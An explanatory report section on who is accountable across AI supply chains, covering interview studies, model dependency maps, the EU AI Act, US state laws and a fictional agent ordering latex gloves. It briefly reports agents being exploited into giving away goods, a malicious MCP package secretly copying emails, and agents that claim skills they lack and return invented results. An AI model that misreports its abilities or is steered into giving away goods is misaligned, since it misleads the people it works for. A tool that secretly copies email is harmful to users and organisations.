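Companies in the ad auctions often used contracts to pass responsibility to others, as Vectaury and Criteo did for obtaining users' consent. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, found that engineers also pass responsibility along without a contract. They interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Most acknowledged that AI could cause harm but thought preventing it was someone else's job, almost always someone outside their own team.

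Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modularity, which means dividing software into parts so that people can work on one without understanding the others. One interviewee, whose work was far from any particular use, compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment and has a customer who uses it to produce gun barrels. Another had built a translation demo from existing components. He thought the client who deployed the service had final responsibility, and he expected the next engineer to know about bias. A technical lead who made virtual-reality software for defence clients was relieved that program managers dealt with the users.

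In Alder's chain, an engineer at Quillon could similarly say that the model is general, an engineer at Claimwright could say that the customer sets the threshold, and a manager at Alder could say that the vendor tested the tool. Each statement would be true. Some division of labour is also sensible, since Quillon's engineers shouldn't have to study every insurance policy. It becomes a problem when no one is assigned an important task, such as retesting the tool after an update.

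Some interviewees did act on what they saw. One engineer looked through a client's training videos and saw garment workers working from six in the morning until nine at night. The client called the project "object tracking", but she realised that the system would also record when workers took breaks. Her team gave the project low priority until the client lost interest. She may have been the only person there who had watched the videos, which suggests that separating engineers from the people affected makes such objections less likely. The interviews help explain how a reasonable person comes to hold these attitudes, but they are several years old and can't establish how common the attitudes are.

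Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) go further in *No One to Blame*, concluding that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort". For example, punishing an AI system achieves nothing, so accountability fails if the system is the only actor anyone can identify. The study combined 15 earlier papers with interviews with 27 AI professionals (13 with technical backgrounds, seven with legal backgrounds and seven with a mixture of social and technical backgrounds). The interviews also showed that some practitioners were unaware of the standards they were supposed to meet, a problem the earlier papers had missed.

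When Nguyen and colleagues say "regardless of effort," they mean that effort fails as long as the arrangement stays the same. They accept that changing the arrangement may make accountability possible. In Alder's case, the change could be as modest as recording model versions and having an employee check refusals.

Both sets of interviews were with professionals, not people in Marta's position. Someone whose insurer has refused a claim might care more about whether anyone at Alder can reverse the decision than about which supplier was at fault. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of about five years of studies, also finds a gap and calls for research on the whole chain, from model providers to deployers.

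### Mapping what models depend on

Quillon's model has its own suppliers, including other models. A developer may use one model to write training data for a second, to filter that data or to grade the second model's answers. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) traced these connections for 15 families of models, using technical reports published between 2023 and 2025. It found 2,778 dependencies among 1,161 items, including models, datasets and websites. Some items were nine steps away from the finished model. One researcher built the maps by hand, and a second checked a sample of 285 dependencies and almost always agreed on how to classify them.

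OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has the largest map, with 681 items, while OpenAI's GPT-4 has 38. OpenAI disclosed much less about how it made its model, so the smaller map does not mean that GPT-4 depended on less. A regulator that judged companies by the size of their maps would penalise the more open ones. Even the open developers could not account for everything, and 14 of the 15 maps include at least one source that nobody has named.

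OLMo 3 also shows how a developer's precautions can fail beyond its accountability horizon. Its developers avoided using Meta's Llama models directly because of licence restrictions, but Hong and colleagues found Llama further up the chain. Llama 3.1 had rewritten prompts in one dataset, a second dataset reused some of them, and these ended up in OLMo 3's training data. Whether this breaches the licence is a legal question that can't be settled from the map, but the developers had missed Llama's involvement when they checked their immediate sources.

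Most developers don't trace a model's origins beyond its immediate parent, the model it was adapted from. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing them, and 95 who build software with those models. Only 27.9 percent of the publishers and 31.4 percent of the users looked further back than the parent. The true figures may be lower, because only about 7 percent of invited publishers and 5 percent of invited users took part, and people who care about a model's origins were probably more likely to answer. Publishers blamed incomplete documentation partly on lack of time.

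### Mapping the companies

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) mapped organisations instead of models. They started with 36 major model providers and searched Google month by month for partnerships, investments and other deals since November 2022. They then used a language model to extract the relationships from more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and other documents. After removing duplicates and rarely mentioned names, they had 4,520 organisations. They checked 50 of the extracted relationships by hand and confirmed 45. Of the other five, four had sources they could no longer check and one had the wrong status.

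To measure concentration, they calculated each company's share of the documented relationships between companies, then summed the squares of those shares to get the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). If N companies had equal shares, the index would be N × (1/N)², or 1/N. Dividing 1 by the index therefore gives the number of companies with equal shares that would produce the same index.

| Part of the network | Companies | Share held by the most connected 10 percent | HHI | Equivalent number of equal companies |
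|---|---|---|---|---|
| All relationships | 3,677 | 80.0% | 0.020 | 51 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 0.054 | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 0.036 | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 0.026 | 38 |

Relationships involving models are about as concentrated as if 28 equal companies held them all, although 1,204 companies take part. This measure counts relationships rather than market share, so a small pilot project has the same weight as a contract worth billions. Cen and colleagues expect that figures based on revenue would show more concentration. The search also exaggerates the importance of the 36 providers it started from, because it looked for documents about them.

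Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, but their measures conflict. The share held by the most connected companies has grown since late 2023. They also report a rise in the number of equal companies that would produce the same level of concentration, which points towards less concentration. Their finding that a few companies connect many parts of the industry is more secure. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and NVIDIA have the most links between groups of companies that otherwise deal mainly within their own group, so a failure at one of the four could spread widely.

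### The two systems compared

| Question | Ad auction | AI supply chain like Alder's |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the data? | Every DSP that the exchange sends a bid request to, including the losers | Identified suppliers, mostly under contract |
| How long do links last? | Each auction takes a fraction of a second, and the winner may differ every time | Each call is brief, but the same companies usually handle the next one |
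| Who can change a component? | Each company changes its own software; Google could change the rules for many publishers at once | The model provider can change the model for all its customers at once |
| Can anyone reproduce the outcome? | Rarely, because budgets and rival bids have changed | Often, if someone kept the input and the model version |
| How concentrated is supply? | Thousands of recipients, but Google is active at every stage | Many products, but few suppliers of leading models and computing power |

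Ad auctions and AI supply chains differ less in how long companies work together than the table might suggest. Midmarket and Larkbid trade for years, and only the auction winner changes from one page load to the next. Cen and colleagues found documents linking Microsoft and OpenAI in all 48 months they studied. Long relationships make it easier to agree in advance who will keep records and who will give notice of changes, but they also make it harder to leave a supplier that refuses.

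AI supply chains most closely resemble ad auctions in that one company can change a component that others rely on. Google varied its fee from sale to sale, which publishers could hardly detect, and Quillon can alter Claimwright's product without Claimwright changing any code. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, describe a hypothetical hospital example. A supplier improves its speech-to-text model overall, but the new version makes more mistakes with some medical terms when doctors have certain accents. The faulty notes go into another company's tool for detecting sepsis, which becomes less accurate. Some hospitals drop the sepsis tool, and its maker may not know that the speech-to-text supplier exists.

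Hopkins and colleagues also consider what would happen if one company owned every component. That company could trace and repair the fault more easily, but it would have little reason to admit it, and the hospital could not reject one bad component without giving up the rest. Google held a similar position in advertising. If Stackhouse bought Quillon and Claimwright, Alder might get the fault repaired faster but get a worse explanation of what went wrong.

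### Where the comparison fails

Exchanges broadcast bid requests, whereas AI service calls usually go to identified recipients. Alder can tell Marta that it sent her documents to Claimwright, and Claimwright can name Stackhouse, so she knows where to send deletion requests. She therefore avoids most of the difficulty Ana had in finding Pinebid, unless the tool is an agent that chooses other services while it works. Cobbe and colleagues note that providers may use customers' data to improve their own services. What a model learned from Marta's claim could therefore still affect other customers' products, even if those customers never received her documents.

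AI decisions are harder to explain than those of advertising software, which engineers could mostly explain one part at a time. A Google engineer could find the code that gave AdX the best rival bid and say what it did. Some parts were less clear because bidders also use statistical predictions to set their prices. But Quillon's engineers can inspect every number in their model and still be unable to say why an old stain counted for more than the word "suddenly". Claimwright could ask the model to explain itself, but Reed and colleagues warn that the answer may sound plausible without necessarily reflecting how the model reached its result. A court-appointed monitor with full access to Quillon's systems would therefore learn less from reading them than Google's monitor can.

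The monitor could learn more from experiments. Claimwright could delete the sentence about the stain and resubmit the report, repeating this many times to allow for random variation in the model's answers. If the score fell from 83 to 40, Alder could tell Marta that the tool had given too much weight to an old repair, and correct the decision. Nobody can easily rerun an ad auction this way, because the other bidders' budgets and information have changed since. Quillon's inability to explain its model therefore doesn't excuse Alder from giving Marta an answer.

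A supplier's influence is also harder to remove from an AI model than from an ad auction. Midmarket can stop sending bid requests to Pinebid tomorrow, though Pinebid keeps the data it already has. Training data has lasting effects on the model itself. Hong and colleagues describe how Anthropic accidentally trained an early version of Claude 4 on web text that included false statements generated by Claude 3, and the new model then repeated them. If Quillon found a similar problem in data it had bought and ended the supplier's contract, its model would keep scoring claims the same way until Quillon retrained or otherwise corrected it.

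## How does current law divide duties among AI companies?

A warning from Quillon, a retest by Claimwright or a human check at Alder could have prevented the wrong refusal of Marta's claim. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), in force since August 2024, has rules for companies in all three positions, but it did not clearly require any of these precautions. Most of its duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, and Alder was probably not using one.

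Laws in California, New York and Illinois instead place duties on the large companies that develop the most advanced models, and place few duties on the companies that build products from those models or use them.

### Three roles under the AI Act

The Act gives different duties to the model provider, the system provider and the deployer. It doesn't define a separate role for a cloud company like Stackhouse.

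| Role | Main duties | When they arise |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider (Quillon) | Keep technical documentation for regulators; give system providers information about the model; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training data | For every general-purpose model, with some exemptions for open ones |
| System provider (Claimwright) | Manage risks; test accuracy; build in logging and human oversight; write instructions; show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it | Only if the system is high-risk |
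| Deployer (Alder) | Follow the instructions; assign a competent person to oversee the system; monitor it; keep logs; tell people that the system is helping to decide about them | Only if the system is high-risk |

The European Commission's *Article 53*, an official web page with the current text, sets out Quillon's duties. If Quillon used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train the model, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". Quillon would then also have to evaluate the model for such risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. These extra duties concern large-scale harm from very capable models, so a tendency to misjudge old stains is unlikely to qualify.

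### Why the claims tool is probably not high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. For insurance, it covers tools that assess risk or set prices for life and health cover, but not home insurance. Marta would probably have had the same problem with a health policy. The European Commission's *Essential Services* explains that software that checks whether a health insurance claim is valid, or works out how much to pay, falls outside the list because it neither assesses risk nor sets a price.

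There is some logic to this, because a bad risk score can stop a person from getting insured at all, whereas Marta already has a contract and can take Alder to court. But few people would sue over €1,800, and Marta would find it hard to challenge a score she may not know exists.

The classification can also depend on what else the tool does. According to the Irish law firm William Fry, the Commission's draft guidelines treat a whole system as high-risk if its broad purpose includes one high-risk use. If Claimwright added a function for pricing health insurance, its tool might become high-risk even when scoring leaks. The German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte notes in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that the Commission presented this draft in May 2026 with no timetable for adopting it. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the CJEU can settle what the Act means.

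Marta's most useful right comes from Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Even where a contract makes such decisions necessary, the person can demand that a human review them. Alder refused Marta's claim automatically, so she could ask an employee to read the plumber's report, and would probably get her money. But that employee could correct the mistake without discovering that Quillon's update had affected other customers too.

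### The same tool in a housing office

Suppose Eastmoor, an invented city in the EU, wants software to judge who qualifies for social housing. The European Commission gives this as an example of a high-risk use. If Claimwright sells a housing version under its own name, it has all the duties of a system provider and Eastmoor has all the duties of a deployer.

These duties would have helped in a case like Marta's. Claimwright would have to manage known risks, and it knew that model updates can change scores. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to suspend a system it has reason to think presents a risk, and to inform the provider and the authorities. A sudden jump in refusals would be hard for Eastmoor to ignore. Eastmoor would also have to keep any system logs under its control for at least six months. If the logs are on Stackhouse's servers, Eastmoor should make sure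 its contract gives it access to them.

A company can also become the provider of a high-risk system that somebody else built. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three events that cause this:

- **Rebranding.** Eastmoor puts its own name on Claimwright's housing tool. A contract can still leave the duties with Claimwright.
- **Substantial modification.** Eastmoor changes the tool in a way that Claimwright's original assessment did not plan for and that affects whether it meets the requirements.
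- **A new purpose.** Eastmoor buys the insurance tool, which is not high-risk, and uses it to judge housing applications.

In each case, Claimwright stops being the provider of that system. It must still give Eastmoor technical documentation, describe the tool's known limitations and the ways it can fail, and provide access for testing. The city needs this help to assess the software.

But Claimwright can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its tool into a high-risk system. The exemption is fair to a company that tested its software only on burst pipes. But it also gives every supplier a reason to put the same sentence in its standard terms, which would leave the customers who most need help with no right to it under this rule. The exemption applies even if the supplier does nothing to enforce the clause, whereas in the Vectaury case the French regulator refused to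 accept a contract clause as proof that somebody had asked for consent.

Another part of Article 25 may fill some of the gap. The provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models, tools or services must agree in writing what information, access and help the provider will receive. This covers Quillon and probably Stackhouse. Eastmoor could argue that it also covers Claimwright, although Claimwright would reply that it never agreed to supply a housing tool. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, made breaches of both duties punishable by fines. For a large company, the maximum fine under the Act is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

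### What applies in December 2026

Eastmoor and Claimwright have none of these duties yet. The July amendment postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems, including Articles 25 and 26, because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up enforcement authorities.

| Rules | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Banned uses of AI | In force since February 2025; new bans on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent began on 2 December 2026 |
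| Duties of model providers | In force since August 2025; models already on the market by then have until August 2027 |
| Telling people when they are dealing with AI, and marking AI-generated content | In force since August 2026; older systems had until 2 December 2026 to start marking content |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as housing decisions | Postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
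| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Postponed from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

In *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the international law firm White & Case advises businesses that the delay gives them more time but does not materially reduce the work.

For some systems the delay will be much longer. The new rules apply to high-risk systems already on the market before the starting date only if their design changes significantly afterward. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. If Eastmoor starts using the housing tool in November 2027, it could use the tool to reject applicants for almost three years before the duties apply.

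It is unclear whether a new model from Quillon would count as a significant change to the design of Claimwright's tool. If it does, Quillon decides when Claimwright's and Eastmoor's duties begin, perhaps without knowing that either company exists. Otherwise, Claimwright could replace the most important component of its tool and still benefit from the delay. The first reading fits the rule's purpose better, since a tool with a new model may behave quite differently from the one previously on the market.

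### What Quillon has to tell Claimwright

Quillon's duties under Article 53 already apply, including its duty to inform companies that build its model into their products. Its documentation must give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and Quillon must keep it up to date. *Annex 12*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act's list of minimum contents, includes the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can go into, the rules on acceptable use and the release date. The list also covers technical matters, such as the format of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training data.

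Claimwright would learn from this that a new version existed, but probably not that it gave higher scores to reports that mentioned old stains, because Quillon had never tested it on plumbers' reports. Article 53 does not expressly require Quillon to warn customers before replacing a model, or to keep the old version available while they test the new one. Quillon can also withhold trade secrets.

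The documentation goes to companies that integrate the model into a system, so Alder has no right to it. If the system were high-risk, Alder would at least receive Claimwright's instructions. Because it isn't, Alder gets only what its contract provides.

Companies that release their models openly, with the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) available to anyone, need not prepare this documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk. Article 25 exempts the makers of most open-source components from signing written agreements with providers of high-risk systems, but not the makers of general-purpose models. A developer whose model thousands of people have downloaded may struggle to comply because it cannot know which of them are building high-risk systems.

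### When changing a model makes a company its provider

Claimwright might also fine-tune the model by training it further on old insurance claims. It then has to work out whether it has become the provider of a new model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission's guidelines are meant to help companies with this. Under the version published in July 2025, a company becomes the provider of a modified model if modifying it takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

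A common estimate of training compute, counted in arithmetic operations, is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Suppose Quillon's model has 70 billion parameters and Quillon trained it on 7 trillion tokens. That took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold for a modifier is about 10²⁴. Claimwright fine-tunes the model on 100,000 old claims of 2,500 tokens each, or 250 million tokens in all. This takes about 10²⁰ operations, roughly one ten-thousandth of the threshold. To reach it, Claimwright would need more than 900 million claims.

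Claimwright may not know how much computing power Quillon used. In that case, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of a fixed figure, which is 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. Claimwright's computing would still be only about 1/300 of the lower threshold. A company that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes, not the whole model.

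The threshold spares thousands of small companies from the duties of a model provider, and they can usually check whether they fall below it with a short calculation. But computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. If Alder's staff had wrongly refused many of those 100,000 claims, fine-tuning could teach the model to repeat their mistakes, and Quillon's documentation would no longer describe how the model handles leaks. Only Claimwright could explain the change, but because its tool is not high-risk, the Act would not require it to document the change.

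### The AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises model providers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them. It can also demand information, test their models and order them to reduce risks or withdraw a model.

The July amendment also put the AI Office in charge of two kinds of finished AI systems, with exceptions such as AI in regulated products. The first kind is systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model. The second is systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. The European Union gave the Office broad powers over these systems. It can enter business premises, copy records, question staff, order a company to preserve data, and require access to an AI system with an explanation of how it works. A company that resists can face penalties of up to 5 percent of its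 average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

On 12 October 2026 the Commission published a draft procedure for these cases. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that the draft covers access to evidence, business secrets and time limits. The amendment gives the Office five years to impose a fine. Under the draft, any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. Companies under investigation could see the evidence only through outside advisers. Consultation closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules before the end of the year.

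Restarting the time limit for fines would prevent a company from escaping one by dragging out an investigation, but it would also reduce the pressure on the Office to finish. The Irish inquiry into Google's auctions has already lasted seven and a half years. The amendment requires the Office to tell a national authority within four months whether it will take up a case, but sets no deadline for completing one. It also promises the Office "adequate resources" without specifying an amount, though the Office can recover investigation costs from a company that broke the rules.

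### The American state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers of frontier models (the most advanced general models) to publish a framework explaining how they manage serious risks. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report an incident within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by The Paypers, a payments industry publication.

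Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require such audits. Auditors can test whether a developer follows its published framework, which readers cannot tell from the framework alone. How much the audits reveal will depend on what the auditors may inspect and how independent they are.

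These laws would not help Marta even if she lived in Chicago. California's addresses catastrophic risks, which it defines as single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Quillon might be too small for the laws to cover, and Claimwright and Alder do not develop frontier models.

### Would either design have worked for the ad auctions?

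The AI Act makes companies' roles clear earlier than the GDPR does. Under the GDPR, it took six years to settle whether IAB Europe was a controller, whereas a regulator can usually identify the provider of an AI system from the name on the product. The state laws leave even less room for dispute because they rely mainly on a developer's revenue and the computing power it used.

Under the AI Act, companies can instead dispute whether a system is high-risk, as the insurance examples show, or whether a change to it was substantial. Someone could argue that Quillon became the provider of Eastmoor's housing tool by replacing the model inside it, because Article 25 applies to any third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system. It seems more natural to blame Claimwright, which chose to build on a model that somebody else could change. But the text does not rule out the first reading,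 and each company would prefer the one that favours it.

Neither design helps a company see much beyond its immediate partners. Under the AI Act, Quillon informs Claimwright and Claimwright informs Eastmoor. Eastmoor sends warnings to Claimwright and the authorities, but Article 26 does not require anyone to pass them on to Quillon, which could have checked whether other customers had the same problem. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that duties on providers to disclose information do not adequately address responsibility spread across many companies. The state laws require developers to publish their frameworks, so Alder can read one without a contract, but it would find a discussion of catastrophic risks and probably nothing about its claims tool.

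Inspection is also divided. If Eastmoor's tool treated applicants unfairly, a national authority would investigate Claimwright and the city, while the AI Office would be responsible for Quillon. If Quillon bought Claimwright, the Office would become responsible for both companies, but Eastmoor would remain under national supervision. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this division could delay action on AI agents, and the same difficulty applies to a simpler tool.

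The AI Act does let a national authority ask the AI Office to obtain information about a model that the authority needs but cannot get itself. The authority could then reconstruct what happened by combining Quillon's records from the Office with the other records from its own investigation. This will work only if the companies kept their records and the Office answers promptly. The companies in the ad auction answered to different national regulators, and no authority had a comparable way to gather their records. The state laws don't give regulators one either, since they cover only the developer.

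### Should the model provider carry more of the burden?

The strongest practical reason to regulate model providers is that only a few are important. Regulators could inspect the small group of companies that dominate the relationships involving models on Cen and colleagues' map of the industry, but not every insurer, employer and housing office that uses a model. The FTC likewise could not pursue every company that might be harvesting auction data. One correction by Quillon also protects the customers of every product built on its model.

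Quillon can retrain the model or restore an old version, but its customers cannot. Reed and colleagues observe that companies that adapt models for particular uses are often smaller and less technically capable than the developers. If the law makes Claimwright responsible for faults in a model it cannot inspect or repair, the company can do little except test the results and hope to find another supplier.

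The usual reply is that a model provider cannot foresee every use. Quillon did not know about Alder's threshold, and a higher score is harmless if an employee reads the file. Because no company knows both the model and all its uses, Reed and colleagues conclude that putting the whole burden on any one party would make that party liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. Microsoft, which sells both models and cloud services, funded their project and would benefit from a rule that left most responsibility with users. Their argument is still sound, but it also counts against leaving all the responsibility with Alder.

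An overly broad duty could also backfire. If Quillon were responsible for every decision made with its model, it might prohibit insurance and housing uses in its terms but do little to enforce the ban. Some customers would ignore the ban and then have a reason to hide their use from the company best able to help them.

The state laws partly avoid this objection by limiting developers' duties to dangers that depend heavily on what the model can do. A model that could help somebody build a biological weapon is dangerous in many products, so its developer can test for that ability without knowing who the customers are. This approach works poorly for ordinary mistakes such as Marta's, which depend on thresholds, documents and staffing that the developer never sees.

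But some upstream duties require no foresight. Without knowing anything about leaks or insurance, Quillon could announce each update a month ahead, keep the old version running in the meantime, and pass on other customers' reports of unexpected changes. Claimwright could then run old claims through both versions, notice that some scores had risen from 74 to 83, and tell Alder to change its threshold before the update took effect. For high-risk systems, the written agreements under Article 25 could include such terms from December 2027. For tools like Alder's, Claimwright would have to negotiate them itself, with little bargaining power.

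## Who answers when an AI agent chooses its partners as it works?

Alder's claims tool used the same suppliers for every claim, so Alder could have listed them all before Marta's pipe burst. *Explaining agentic AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes software that receives a goal, breaks it into steps and keeps working without a person approving each action. An agent like this can choose some of its suppliers during the task, so the only list of the companies that contributed may be in the agent's own records, if it kept any.

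### One wrong order

Suppose Rowan House, a care home, rents a purchasing agent from Fetchwell, which built it on Quillon's model (all three companies are fictional). The manager asks the agent for 20 boxes of latex-free gloves by Friday, for no more than €150. Dara, one of the nurses, is allergic to latex.

The agent searches a public catalogue of other companies' agents and finds one run by Medley, a wholesaler that Rowan House has never used. Medley's agent offers gloves with the product code G-417 at €6.50 a box and describes them as "powder-free". Fetchwell's agent checks whether they contain latex by looking up the code in a free product database run by Codebook, which it also found in the catalogue. Codebook's entry, written before the manufacturer changed the material, lists the gloves as "latex-free". A second tool, Parcelwise, confirms delivery by Friday. The agent orders 20 boxes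 for €130. The gloves contain latex, and Dara gets a rash before anyone reads the side of the box.

Medley never claimed the gloves were latex-free, and Codebook never promised its data were current. Fetchwell's agent did check, which some human buyers would not have done, but it relied on a source nobody had vetted and did not ask Medley.

| Link | Before the task | During the task |
|---|---|---|
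| Rowan House and Fetchwell | Subscription contract | The agent acts on the manager's request |
| Fetchwell and Quillon | Contract for the model | The model picks the supplier and the tools |
| Fetchwell and Parcelwise | Contract; Fetchwell installed the tool | The agent asks for a delivery date |
| Fetchwell and Codebook | None | The agent looks up the gloves |
| Rowan House and Medley | None | The order probably creates a contract of sale |
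| Medley and Codebook | None | None, although Codebook described Medley's product |

In the ad auction, Harbour News had no contract with Pinebid, but Midmarket had admitted Pinebid as a bidder and could have excluded it. No company had admitted Codebook in a similar way.

The orchestrator is whoever divides the task among models, tools and other agents, and several companies could fit that description. Fetchwell fits it best for the glove order. Its software divided the task, and the company decided to let the agent use tools the agent found by itself, an ability Fetchwell could have switched off. Fetchwell might reply that Rowan House set the goal and that Quillon's model chose Codebook. Medley's agent would also be an orchestrator if it asked a warehouse's agent to pack the boxes.

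Real agents have made stranger mistakes in business. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine, sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked. A later version, with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, did much better at Anthropic. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. These were small trials with models from 2025, and some customers exploited the agent, so we cannot infer from them how often a current agent gets an ordinary order wrong.

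### What the protocols carry

Two protocols have become the usual way to send such messages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools such as Codebook. Agent2Agent (A2A), which began at Google, connects agents to one another. Lotfi, Karim and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Agentic AI* that more than 150 organisations have adopted A2A.

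To use Codebook through MCP, Fetchwell's agent reads a description of the tool, sends a request with the code G-417 and gets an answer. The two sides used to exchange some technical details once, at the start of a session. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) explains that since the July 2026 version of MCP, every request has included those details. A tool's operator can also label it, for instance as read-only or destructive. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026) calls these labels hints because the operator is describing its own tool.

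The July version also tightened the checks on permission. Where a tool requires a login, the agent's software must check which server issued the permission, if the reply names one, and may not reuse one server's credentials with another. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, argues that this makes it harder for one system to accept a permission meant for another. These checks would not have helped Dara, because the agent was allowed to consult Codebook and the error was in Codebook's answer.

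A tool can also change after someone has checked it. Lotfi and colleagues describe postmark-mcp, a package that behaved properly for fifteen releases until its supplier added a line that secretly copied every outgoing email to an attacker. The package reached hundreds of organisations before it was removed. They also cite 99 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities connected with MCP in 2025, though that figure does not show how many were exploited.

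In A2A, Medley publishes an Agent Card, a file with its agent's address and a list of its skills. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes the agents as "potentially opaque", meaning that they can work together without access to each other's internal state. This lets rivals cooperate without revealing how their systems work, but Fetchwell's agent cannot find out which model or stock list Medley's agent uses to produce its answers.

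Medley can sign its card with a private key. Its software first puts the card into a standard form, so that the same content always produces the same text, and then signs that text. Fetchwell's software fetches the matching public key and checks the signature. If someone has altered the card to send orders to another address, the check fails. But a fraudster can also sign a card. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, points out that after checking the signature, the recipient still has to decide whether to trust the organisation that holds the key. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* adds that a valid signature does not show that the agent is safe or reliable. The protocol also does not test the skills listed on the card, so an agent can claim abilities it lacks and return invented results.

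Passing work to another agent hides even more. If Medley's agent hands the order to a warehouse's agent, the warehouse learns that Medley sent it but not that Rowan House wanted the gloves or on what terms. According to Lotfi and colleagues, A2A doesn't carry the original customer's identity from one agent to the next, so each agent can identify only its immediate caller. Advertising contracts that were "only one level deep" had the same limit. Standards already exist for a signed record of the whole chain of delegation, but the agent protocols leave them optional, so an agent at the end of the chain can't count on earlier agents having used them.

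### Identifiers, mandates and logs

Three kinds of record could fill some of these gaps.

| Record | What it would show about the gloves | Who holds it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Which organisation controls Medley's agent | A registry, or Medley's own web domain | A thief has the key, or a genuine company runs a bad agent |
| Signed payment mandate | That Rowan House allowed a purchase of up to €150 | Rowan House, Medley and the payment company | The order is within the limits and still wrong |
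| Activity log | Each request and reply, with its time | Each company, for its own part | A company kept no log, deleted it or will not share it |

Agent identifiers often build on web domains. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, offers agent names tied to a domain and to digital certificates. Other schemes use a blockchain, including Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, which is unusually explicit that if an entry names no method for establishing trust, the standard is "only for discovery, not for trust".

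A payment mandate is a permission that the customer signs. Ghumare notes that payment lies outside A2A, and that Google Cloud and PayPal are working on a separate layer for it. Rowan House's mandate might read "gloves, up to €150, by Friday". Medley and the payment company could then check the signature and the amount without relying on Fetchwell for either. That would stop an agent from spending €15,000, but it would not have stopped the order for latex gloves. To block that order, the mandate would have to include "latex-free" in a form that software could compare with Medley's product data, which contained nothing about latex.

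Rowan House could instead sign only the final basket. A2A has a status for this kind of pause, and approval at one point does not automatically cover later steps. The manager would see "G-417, powder-free, €130" and might wonder about latex, but she rented the agent to avoid reading baskets. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) argue in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a workshop of thirty experts, that a human overseer needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, authority to act and a procedure to follow. The manager could cancel the order, but she lacked the information that would have given her a reason to.

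Logs would be the most useful of the three after the event. Fetchwell's logs would show that Codebook answered "latex-free", and Codebook's might show how old the entry was. But Lotfi and colleagues report that such logs are neither standardised nor compulsory, and Jenkins and colleagues warn that another company may hold the logs an investigator needs. Ghumare adds that when a request passes through agents and tools, each layer keeps its own record. Including a shared task number in every call would let someone match these records afterwards. PwC could match records for only 12 percent of the ad impressions it studied in 2020.

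Knowing that number must not be enough to gain access. Lotfi and colleagues warn that in A2A, another authenticated user who obtains a conversation's number may be able to read its history or tamper with later tasks. The version 1.0 rules, as Ghumare describes them, forbid giving access to a task just because someone knows its number, so the risk depends partly on whether companies follow the specification.

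Detailed logs also expose people's private information. If the manager had written that Dara was allergic, a complete log would put a nurse's medical information on several companies' servers. Jenkins and colleagues suggest layered records that reveal different parts to different people. In this case, Codebook would need to keep only the product code, its answer and the time, and Rowan House could keep the reason for the request.

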